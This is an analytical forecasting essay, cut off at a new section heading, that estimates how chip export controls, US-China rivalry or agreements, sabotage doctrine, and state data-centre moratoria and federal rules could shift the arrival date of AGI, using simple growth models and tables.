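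China had largely refused deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips even before Nvidia stopped them, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). This complicates the arguments both for and against export controls. A government that turns away chips it may legally buy is already pursuing self-sufficiency, and looser controls would do little to change its mind. But four years of American restrictions may have persuaded it that foreign supply was unsafe, in which case critics were right that the earlier controls pushed China toward self-sufficiency.

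China had also set targets for its own chip industry well before 2022, so only part of its effort is a response to the controls. More orders do not quickly solve a shortage of memory or chipmaking machines. Analysts in Lin's report expect Huawei to fill part of the shortfall by 2027, but they expect the performance gap with the best American models to widen first.

A forecaster can turn the dispute into a date. Suppose controls cut China's compute to a fraction *k* of what it would otherwise be, but raise its yearly growth from a factor of *g*<sub>0</sub> to *g*<sub>1</sub>. China catches up with where it would have been after

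*t* = ln(1 / *k*) / ln(*g*<sub>1</sub> / *g*<sub>0</sub>) years.

If controls halve China's compute and raise its growth from 2 to 2.3 times a year, *t* is about five years. Counting from the end of 2026, China would have 34% less compute than without controls at the end of 2028, but 76% more at the end of 2035. Given these numbers, someone who expects AGI in 2028 should think the controls lengthen the American lead, while someone who expects it in 2035 could conclude that they shorten it.

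The timing of the crossover depends heavily on how much controls raise growth, which nobody has measured. If they raise it only to 2.1 times a year, the crossover comes after 14 years instead of five. The critics' argument holds only if controls cause a large and lasting increase in growth and AGI arrives fairly late.

### Adding controls to a forecast

Chip export controls can change both the gap between American and Chinese models and the date when anyone first reaches AGI, but they affect the gap much more.

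On the Institute for Progress's forecast, rented chips would provide 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If China lost them all without replacing any, it would have 6.0 million. China's total was due to grow 1.9 times in 2027, so the loss would set its compute back by ln(8.8 / 6.0) / ln 1.9, or about seven months. ChinaTalk's figure of six months is close to this, but its article measures the lead in compute, in months. If compute accounts for only half of AI progress, Chinese models would fall about three and a half months further behind.

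The scenarios below start from today's lag of six and a half months and apply this calculation. The low end of each change assumes that compute accounts for half of progress, and the high end assumes that it accounts for all progress.

| Scenario | What happens to China's compute by the end of 2027 | US-China gap in 2028 | Date of the first AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter | BIS refuses nearly all rental licences and China loses 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 10–14 months | Up to two weeks sooner |
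| Unchanged | The rental rule stays but enforcement is patchy, and China loses half as much | 8–10 months | About a week sooner |
| Looser | BIS licenses most rentals, sales resume and Beijing admits 1.2 million H200s | 4–5 months | Up to two weeks later |

These ranges understate the uncertainty. They leave out distillation, which American companies try to prevent by policing their own services. The Institute for Progress's figures suggest that stopping it completely would add about six months to the lead in any scenario. The ranges also assume that smugglers do not replace the rented chips. In practice, rental licences cannot fall to zero unless the Commerce Department wants to enforce its own rule. Whether it does is now in doubt, according to ChinaTalk, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had earlier pressed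 staff to approve sales faster.

Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than strict enforcement or a transactional deal with Beijing. A forecaster who gives the unchanged scenario a 50% chance and the other two 25% each would expect a gap of about eight and a half months in 2028, up from six and a half now.

The effect on when the first AGI arrives is small because American developers are ahead and can use the chips that China loses. Nvidia says that demand for its newest chips is so far above supply that the rental rule will not reduce its revenue. Suppose the rented chips are 3% of the world's AI compute and all of them pass to American developers, who hold 75%. The American developers' compute then rises by 4%, equal to about two weeks of growth. Selling China chips that Americans would otherwise have bought has the opposite effect, although the conditions on H200 licences are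 meant to prevent such sales.

Chinese retaliation could slow AI progress worldwide more than the controls themselves. If a ban on mineral exports cut deliveries of AI chips everywhere by 10% for a year, compute would fall about three and a half weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. A deeper or longer shortage would cause a longer delay, which a forecaster can estimate in the same way as the delay from a partial blockade.

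A forecast needs adjusting only for new changes in the controls, because the trend already reflects past changes. A forecast that runs beyond 2028 should also let the scenario change from year to year. Washington blocked the H20 for three months and kept its ownership rule for six weeks, so any one scenario is unlikely to last until 2030.

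## Judging whether US-China rivalry speeds AI up or an agreement slows it

Export controls mainly affect how far China trails the United States. The wider relationship between the two countries could also affect how soon AGI first arrives, because it influences how much each spends on AI and whether either government would hold back its own developers. Some people expect a race with China to bring AGI sooner, while others hope an agreement will delay it. A forecaster has to judge how likely each is and how large its effect would be.

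### Four states of the relationship

In commercial competition, companies decide how fast to develop AI and governments argue over trade. In a government-led race, at least one government pays for or directs the most advanced AI development to beat the other. Under a negotiated limit, both governments enforce a restriction on what their developers may train or use. In sabotage or open conflict, one country damages the other's AI projects, or the two fight.

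| State | Spending | Secrecy | Safety testing | Date of the first AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial competition | Follows expected profits | Companies guard their methods but release products | Companies decide, under pressure to release | The baseline |
| Government-led race | Higher, though chip supply limits it | Much research becomes classified | Outside testers may lose access | Up to a year sooner |
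| Negotiated limit | Lower if investors expect the limit to last | Lower, because inspectors need access | More time for it | Later by up to the length of the limit |
| Sabotage or open conflict | Shifts to security and repairs | Highest | Little time for it | Later, often by months |

At the end of 2026, the US and China were still in commercial competition. Washington limited China's access to chips, but American companies paid for their own data centres and chose what to build. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was trying to strangle China and said it wanted "strategic stability" and a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

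A government-led race would speed AI up less than one might expect from its budget. AI developers already want more chips than factories can make, so extra public money would at first mostly raise chip prices. A government could achieve more by merging the leading projects. If that multiplied the top developer's compute by 2.5, as in the amateur war simulation described earlier, the gain would equal about a year of growth at 2.6 times a year (ln 2.5 / ln 2.6). AGI would come about six months sooner if compute accounts for half of progress, and almost a year sooner if it accounts for all of it. The gain would come only once, and secrecy would cancel part of it by stopping researchers from learning from each other.

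### How much of today's spending comes from fear of China

American officials talk as if they were in a race, but their remarks are little evidence of why companies build data centres. In *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, Frudd (2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying after his November meeting with Xi Jinping that "whoever wins SI wins". "SI", short for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead".

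Commercial competition explains the timing of the AI spending boom better than rivalry with China does. The boom followed the success of ChatGPT in late 2022, about two years before the Chinese company DeepSeek made most American investors notice Chinese competition. American developers also compete more closely with each other than with Chinese companies. If OpenAI stopped buying compute, it would lose customers to Anthropic and Google long before it lost many to DeepSeek.

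US-China relations then improved in 2026 without any visible drop in spending. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the two leaders holding hands. Over the same months, TSMC raised its sales forecast and the largest cloud companies kept spending heavily. If fear of China drove much of this spending, the thaw should have slowed it a little. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because the technological rivalry continued throughout and customer demand was growing too.

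The response to DeepSeek's release of a cheap, capable model in January 2025 doesn't show whether US-China rivalry speeds AI up. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, but the big American cloud companies kept spending. They may have wanted to beat China, or they may have expected cheaper AI to attract more customers, and either motive would explain the spending.

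Better evidence would come from cases where the two motives would lead companies to act differently. If the new rule on renting chips leaves Chinese developers much further behind by 2028, companies should ease their spending if fear of China drives it, but not if profit does. Internal budget papers, which sometimes come out in lawsuits, would also help. Companies' statements to Congress are much less useful, since a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to mention China.

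The effect on the forecast is small even if fear explains a fair amount of spending. Suppose fear accounts for 10% of all spending on chips, and that money disappears permanently. Compute would settle about 10% below its old path, a delay of six weeks if it grows 2.6 times a year. If fear accounted for 30%, the delay would be four and a half months. The delay would keep growing only if the growth rate fell. If compute grew 2.2 times a year instead of 2.6, developers would be more than seven months behind after three years.

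Projects started out of fear of a rival may also continue after the fear fades. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944, American investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. AI projects motivated by US-China rivalry could likewise continue after relations improve, so better relations may not cut AI spending as much as a forecaster expects.

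Rivalry probably speeds AI up more by giving officials a reason to reject limits on it than by increasing funding. Suppose the chance that Washington imposes a one-year slowdown is 10% with China as a competitor and would be 20% without. Rivalry then makes AGI arrive an average of 0.1 years earlier, or about five weeks. But a baseline forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown already includes this effect, so moving its date earlier because of rivalry would count the effect twice.

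A race could also make AI less safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models several teams that each choose a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins, and the winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. More teams and greater hostility can raise the danger. Knowing how capable the other teams are can also raise it, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut its safety work. The model leaves out customers, regulators and accidents before the race ends, all of which could make a real developer more careful.

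### Whether China's leaders are racing to AGI

Chinese policy in the last few years has emphasised using AI throughout the economy. The targets in the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 include more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan does not set a date for AGI.

China's decision to restrict imports of Nvidia's H200 is stronger evidence, because China gave up good chips to help its own chipmakers. A government that thought AGI was two years away and would decide the balance of power would probably take every good chip it could get. The restrictions make sense for a government that expects the contest to last a decade or more. Capital spending points the same way, with the largest American cloud companies spending more than seven times as much as their Chinese counterparts, though Chinese companies can't easily spend more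 when Washington restricts what they buy.

The evidence doesn't rule out a race. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both said they aim to build AGI or superintelligence, and China has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese government could change its mind quickly if an American company demonstrated something alarming. Secret state projects are possible, although the shortage of advanced chips would limit them too.

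China's leadership is probably putting deployment first and will likely continue to for at least the next year or two. A race could still happen, because one country can race against a rival it has misjudged. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Washington expanded its own missile programme. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

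### What the calls to slow down would change

Calls to slow AI development grew during 2026 and included the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators may discover that a model is dangerous, but development slows only if someone acts on the discovery, so these commitments alone hardly change the date of AGI.

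Coordination could change it, depending on who takes part. If a group of developers pauses for *d* months, and the best developer outside the group is *g* months behind, then the first AGI arrives late by about

min(*d*, *g*) months.

How much a twelve-month pause delays AI progress depends on who takes part. If only the leading company pauses and its nearest rival is two months behind, the delay is two months. If all American developers pause and Chinese ones do not, the delay is six and a half months, the current gap between them. It would probably be somewhat longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down too. Only a pause that includes China would reliably delay progress by the full year.

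Even a joint pause can delay AI by less time than it lasts. Suppose both countries stop training and research for two years but factories keep making chips. When the pause ends, developers have all the compute they had planned, and only their algorithms are two years behind. If algorithms account for half of progress, AI is one year behind. To delay AI by two years, the governments would also have to stop the growth of compute.

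Trump has rejected a slowdown. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. But Frudd also quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes" that he and Xi would work on together, provided they didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value". These statements leave room for a safety rule that costs developers little, but not for a cap on training.

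### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade talks, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During Xi's visit, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

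Bessent explained the aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, but also said that competition would continue. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips six days later, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Talking about AI risks evidently did not stop either government from competing.

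The Shenzhen meeting produced a more specific understanding. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed AI should not start major military operations without a human decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's broader public position that AI should always remain under human control. Even if both armies keep to the understanding, it limits only how they use AI, so a laboratory could still reach AGI just as soon.

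The incident channel is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If the channel works, it could prevent one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, which would reduce the chance of conflict without slowing AI.

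The governments also disagree about where to negotiate a larger agreement. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has called for rules that apply worldwide. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" makes that route unlikely while he is president. A limit agreed by the two countries alone is more plausible, and it would cover most of the world's AI compute.

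The next session of the dialogue was scheduled for 27 November. In a column for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Such duties would delay releases and might catch dangerous models. But a company could still use an unreleased model for its own research, so this kind of agreement would change AI's effects on the public more than the date of AGI.

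### What verification would need

Neither government is likely to slow AI development much unless it can check that the other is slowing down too. Inspectors like those proposed in the draft treaty on superintelligence would have to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, and whether they are being used to train a new model or serve customers. They would also have to find undeclared data centres.

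A small counting error could matter. If China hid 2% of its AI compute, it would have the equivalent of about 92,000 Nvidia H100s. Each can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that in training. Over 100 days the hidden chips could perform

92,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations,

about fifteen times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. With servers and cooling, those chips would draw around 130 megawatts. Satellites and power records might reveal a site that size, but a government could split the chips among ordinary data centres that also do legal work.

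Inspectors would therefore have to see what runs on declared chips too, and both countries would worry about inspectors stealing model weights or military secrets. To protect these secrets, special hardware could report only the size and type of a computation, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. As algorithms improve, a hidden cluster could train a more capable model with the same chips, so the limit would need regular tightening. Research on algorithms is even harder to detect than training.

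Countries sometimes sign agreements they can't check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme. The US-China understanding on military AI has a similar weakness. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A forecaster should give little weight to a promised slowdown until the two governments start building a way to verify it. Building one would probably take at least a year or two.

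### Sabotage and preventive attack

A government that can't negotiate a limit on AI might try to impose one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring countries from seeking sole control of superintelligence. If a country tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first covertly and in the extreme by attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

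The argument holds only if leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their country's survival, because the rival would either dominate everyone or lose control of the system. They must also be able to detect the project before it succeeds. Sabotage must delay the project long enough to matter, and the threat of sabotage must be believable even though carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers.

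Critics doubt most of these. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) questions whether states could see a rival's progress clearly and whether sabotage would stop it for long. AI progress is gradual, so there may be no obvious moment when a normal company project becomes a bid for dominance. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country that threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack has a good reason to wait, whereas one that threatens to strike before its rival succeeds at AI may lose its chance by waiting. In a crisis, that could push both sides to act early.

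Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Deterrence may not need certainty, since even a moderate chance of losing a very expensive data centre could make a developer hesitate. But the same uncertainty gives a government reason to hide and harden its projects, which would make them harder to monitor and the threat less stable. The critics are more persuasive on whether the system would hold in a crisis. There is a stronger case that some covert sabotage might happen than that it would keep the peace.

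RAND has also studied open attack. Burdette and Demelash's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025) treats the decision to attack as depending on leaders' beliefs, including how dangerous the rival's AI would be, whether an attack would work and what losses it would bring. To attack, a leader would have to be fairly confident about all of these. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a leader comes to see a rival's AI as an extreme threat, a 30% chance that the leader then thinks an attack would work, and a 10% chance that the leader then accepts the risk of nuclear war. The overall chance of an attack would then be 0.9%.

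Past decisions about attacking nuclear programmes are a reason for caution about even that figure. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's in 2025, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. The closest parallel is China in the early 1960s, when American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme but decided against it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States and China can now both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an attack on either would be far more dangerous than in any of these cases.

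Forecasters can estimate the effect of sabotage with the same rule they use for pauses. If sabotage stops the leading American developer for six months but another is two months behind, the first AGI arrives about two months late. Sabotage of a Chinese project would hardly change the date while China is behind. Only an attack on many American sites could cause a long delay, and that would almost certainly mean war.

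### Putting probabilities on the four states

A forecaster can give each way out of commercial competition its own annual hazard. If *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hazard of moving to state *i* and *H* is the sum of all the hazards, the chance that the relationship leaves commercial competition within *T* years and goes first to state *i* is

(*h*<sub>*i*</sub> / *H*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−*HT*</sup>).

The table uses annual hazards of 8% for a government-led race, 4% for a negotiated limit and 2% for sabotage or open conflict. These are judgments, and each could reasonably be half or twice as large. A race is the most likely because officials already want to win one and could start it without a foreign partner. A limit needs two willing governments and a working verification system. The conflict figure excludes a war over Taiwan, which has its own hazard.

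| First move from commercial competition | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 57% |
| Government-led race | 14% | 25% |
| Negotiated limit | 7% | 12% |
| Sabotage or open conflict | 3% | 6% |

Suppose AGI is due at the end of 2030, with a 25% chance that a race brings it eight months sooner, a 12% chance that an agreed limit delays it by a year, and a 6% chance that sabotage delays it by six months. The average change is 0.25 × (−8) + 0.12 × 12 + 0.06 × 6, or about −0.2 months. The possible speedup and delays nearly cancel out, so the median hardly moves, but the forecast should be wider in both directions.

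Speeches alone should not change these probabilities much, because both governments talk of racing and cooperating at the same time. Actions that require a government to give something up are more informative.

| Move to | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led race | A government merges developers' compute, classifies their research or pays for much of their new capacity | An official says the country must win |
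| Negotiated limit | Both governments publish a measurable limit, admit inspectors and hold back a model | Another summit statement or an incident hotline |
| Sabotage or open conflict | A government blames its rival for damaging an AI project and retaliates | Spying, or the theft of a model |

Cancelled military talks are an earlier but less reliable warning of conflict. The Korea Times reports that American and Chinese officers discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. If Beijing cancelled such talks, the risk would be higher, though probably not by much. It cancelled several in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and no war followed.

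Forecasters will get more evidence from the meeting between Trump and Xi, due in Miami on 14 and 15 December according to Sky News Arabia, and from the end of the trade truce on 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses, tariffs and limits on rare earths could return, but the rivalry would still be commercial. Joint rules on testing models before release would be more informative. If a forecaster thinks such rules are three times as likely when a negotiated limit is coming as when one is not, seeing them should raise the chance of a limit by the end of 2028 from 7% to about 18%.

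## Allowing for changes in US policy

American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so a change in US policy can affect when AGI first arrives even if no other government acts. Most such changes come from elections, executive orders, state laws, court rulings and public opposition within a working constitutional system. They happen far more often than wars or treaties and usually have much smaller effects.

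A policy slows AI worldwide only if the activity it stops can't easily go somewhere else.

| Change | What developers can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A state stops new data centres | Build in another state or abroad | Activity moves, with a short delay |
| A state makes developers publish safety plans | Comply, since moving may not exempt them | A small cost |
| Congress requires approval before training large models | Very little, unless they can leave the country | A delay, until foreign rivals catch up |
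| Washington restricts work visas | Hire the same people in London or Toronto | Activity moves, with some loss |
| Washington cuts university research | Fund some of the research themselves | A loss that takes years to appear |

### What the 2026 midterms changed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that they won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. They will run the committees from January, which will let them demand documents and call officials and company executives to testify. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts hearings on model testing and safety incidents early in 2027. Senior House Democrats have already asked five AI developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

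Passing laws will be harder, because Donald Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. With 55 seats, Democrats would need five Republican votes to reach 60. To override a veto, they would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Shakeel Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a law within months that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and he thinks Trump might sign it. The National Law Review says many proposals might stall until the 2028 elections. Hashim was writing the morning after a landslide, and the administration has so far opposed binding safety rules. A reasonable guess is a 25–40% chance of a federal law with mandatory testing by the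 end of 2027.

The midterm results are weak evidence that voters want to slow AI. Hashim says AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside some local races. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton. It lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption first among the reasons for the result, and describes discontent with the government's support for AI as another factor.

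Polls show much clearer opposition to data centres. In an August poll for the news site Heatmap, 75% of Americans said they would oppose one near their home, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A year earlier, opinion was about evenly split. But someone who opposes a data centre nearby may not mind one in another state, so these polls are more useful for predicting local bans than national limits on AI.

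### What the Texas pause covered

Texas went from promoting data centres to pausing approvals for them in nine months. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called the state the epicentre of AI development. On 3 August 2026 he ordered regulators to audit every data centre seeking a connection to the main Texas grid, and to approve none until the audit was finished.

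The Texas order did not affect data centres that were already operating, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two kinds of new project that were probably also exempt: those in the roughly 50 counties outside the main grid, such as the counties around El Paso, and those that generate all their own power.

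In September Abbott also paused state environmental permits, which developers need for gas generators. The pause threatened many of the projects that had planned to avoid the grid. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, an analysis by the data center tracking company Cleanview, finds that projects with on-site gas account for 45 of the 88.4 gigawatts planned in Texas.

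Abbott then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter moratorium. Within two weeks the state's environmental regulator resumed issuing permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The grid operator's audit report was due on 10 December. Hinojosa takes office in January, and Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved. Her promise of a moratorium has given developers a reason to get approvals quickly, which could briefly speed up construction.

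How long the restrictions last may depend on the state legislature. A majority of Texas senators have backed a bill that would set rules from September 2027 for data centres' water use, grid connections and tax breaks. If Hinojosa stops grid approvals until then, developers who need the grid will have waited about thirteen months.

Requests to join the grid can easily overstate how much construction the pause stopped, because developers often apply for more sites than they intend to use. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts these requests at 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them for data centres. That is nearly five times Cleanview's figure for planned data centres in Texas.

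### Opposition in other states

In July 2026, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, pausing state environmental permits for those that can use 50 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul expects it to last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that her order has no fixed deadline.

More than 300 cities, towns and counties also have bans or moratoria on data centers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that in November voters backed new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Many of these measures cap a site's power at 25 megawatts or apply for only 180 days. Cleanview estimates that they directly affect at least 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, roughly half a percent of planned US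 capacity.

Courts can weaken local bans. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Hill County, the first in Texas to adopt a moratorium, withdrew it a month later after a developer sued for $100 million. State laws also often protect projects that already have permission.

Governors can affect much more capacity. Cleanview finds that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned data centres, or 41% of the US total. Hashim cites a similar figure, 45%, from Goldman Sachs. But most of the winning candidates promised a pause only until their state writes new rules.

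A pause on new construction would also take time to affect AI, because another 56.7 gigawatts are already under construction across the country. Patel expected the country to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. If that amount doubles every year, the projects now under construction would meet demand until early 2028. Someone who expects AGI before then can mostly ignore the promised moratoria.

### What the cancellation figures measure

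Estimates of the value of data center projects stopped by opponents differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts about $130 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the same group's second-quarter figure as $68 billion. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that $64 billion of investment stopped, while Heatmap counts $130 billion of cancellations. Some of the difference may come from whether trackers include delayed projects.

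Heatmap's total for the first nine months of 2026 is $260 billion, about a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on AI and data centres that year. Opponents probably stopped a smaller share of new AI compute than that, because a project's value can include several years of spending and a developer that loses one site can often use another. Some of the cancelled projects might also never have found the money or power they needed.

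Heatmap's figures could also be too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to invest. The computing capacity that companies bring into use each quarter is a better measure, and Epoch AI has found no clear slowdown in it. A slowdown could still come later, because a data centre cancelled in 2026 might not have opened until 2028.

### How much a moratorium would delay AI

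Suppose a moratorium covers 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for a year, and developers rebuild half of that elsewhere on time. Capacity additions that year fall by 10%. If installed compute was due to double from 1 unit to 2 over the year, it reaches 1.9 instead. The delay in compute is log<sub>2</sub>(2 / 1.9), or 0.07 years, which is about four weeks. If compute accounts for half of AI progress, AI progress falls about two weeks behind.

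The table compares this with larger moratoria and with a blockade of Taiwan that lets through 10% of planned additions.

| Event | Planned additions lost | Delay in compute | Delay in AI if compute is half of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on 20% for a year, half rebuilt | 10% | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Moratorium on 41% for a year, half rebuilt | About 20% | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Moratorium on 41% for a year, none rebuilt | 41% | 4 months | 2 months |
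| Moratorium on 41% for two years, none rebuilt | 41% | 6 months | 3 months |
| Blockade of Taiwan for a year | 90% | 10 months | 5 months |

The longer moratoria are unlikely to cause this much delay, since projects under construction would probably continue. A moratorium also leaves the chips intact, so developers can install them in other buildings, or store them and catch up when the new sites open. As long as chips are scarcer than power, losing some sites may have little effect at first. The delay would be longer if the remaining sites couldn't get enough electricity.

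Developers have several places to build. Cleanview mentions Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, where candidates who supported moratoria lost, as well as Utah and West Virginia. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites Google's plan to spend $15 billion on data centres in Malaysia. The November export rule exempts buyers with an American parent company, so it should not stop Google.

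Moratoria on new data centres could change which American company leads. According to Cleanview, all of OpenAI's planned data centres are in states whose new governors backed a pause during their campaigns. If OpenAI lost a year of growth while Anthropic and Google kept building, its share of compute would fall, even if the date of the first AGI barely moved.

New costs would slow construction less than a ban would. In July a House committee voted 52–0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. This would raise developers' costs, but it might also reduce opposition from people worried about their electricity bills. Oxford Economics, quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, expects stricter policies to make future projects take longer.

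Democratic leaders also want to roll back bonus depreciation, a tax rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once. At a 21% tax rate and 8% interest, spreading the deduction over about five years would make AI servers roughly 3% more expensive. A developer with a fixed budget would buy about 3% less compute. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, this would set the developer back about eleven days.

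### Rules on the most capable models

State laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, mainly require disclosure. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Fines under both laws are small for companies that spend billions on compute. Neither law requires developers to get the state's permission before training a model, so the laws probably have almost no direct effect on when AGI arrives.

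The laws could still have an indirect effect. If developers must report incidents, regulators and voters will learn about more of them, which could increase support for stricter rules. A forecaster should include that effect in the chance of a stricter law, not count it as a delay caused by the reporting itself.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of the laws in court. The National Law Review now considers it much less likely that Congress will override the states, and expects laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to keep setting the standard.

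Trump's most recent step on AI safety was a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which he signed in September 2026 with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accord creates no legal duty and doesn't let auditors stop a training run. It shows that the administration will accept some outside checks on AI companies, but it is weak evidence that Trump would sign a binding law. He could also cite the accord as a reason not to pass one.

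A federal law could matter much more, depending on whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release. Such audits would delay public access but would barely slow research inside the company.

If the rule also covered internal use, it would slow research. Suppose a new model would make a company's research 20% faster, but the government holds it for three months. In that time, the company does work that would have taken two and a half months with the new model, so it ends up two weeks behind. Two such models a year would put it about a month behind. The delay would grow as AI systems did more of the research.

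A law that stopped American developers from training models would delay AI progress the most, though Chinese competition would limit the delay to roughly the time by which China now trails the US. Congress is much more likely to require tests than to ban training.

### Researchers and research funding

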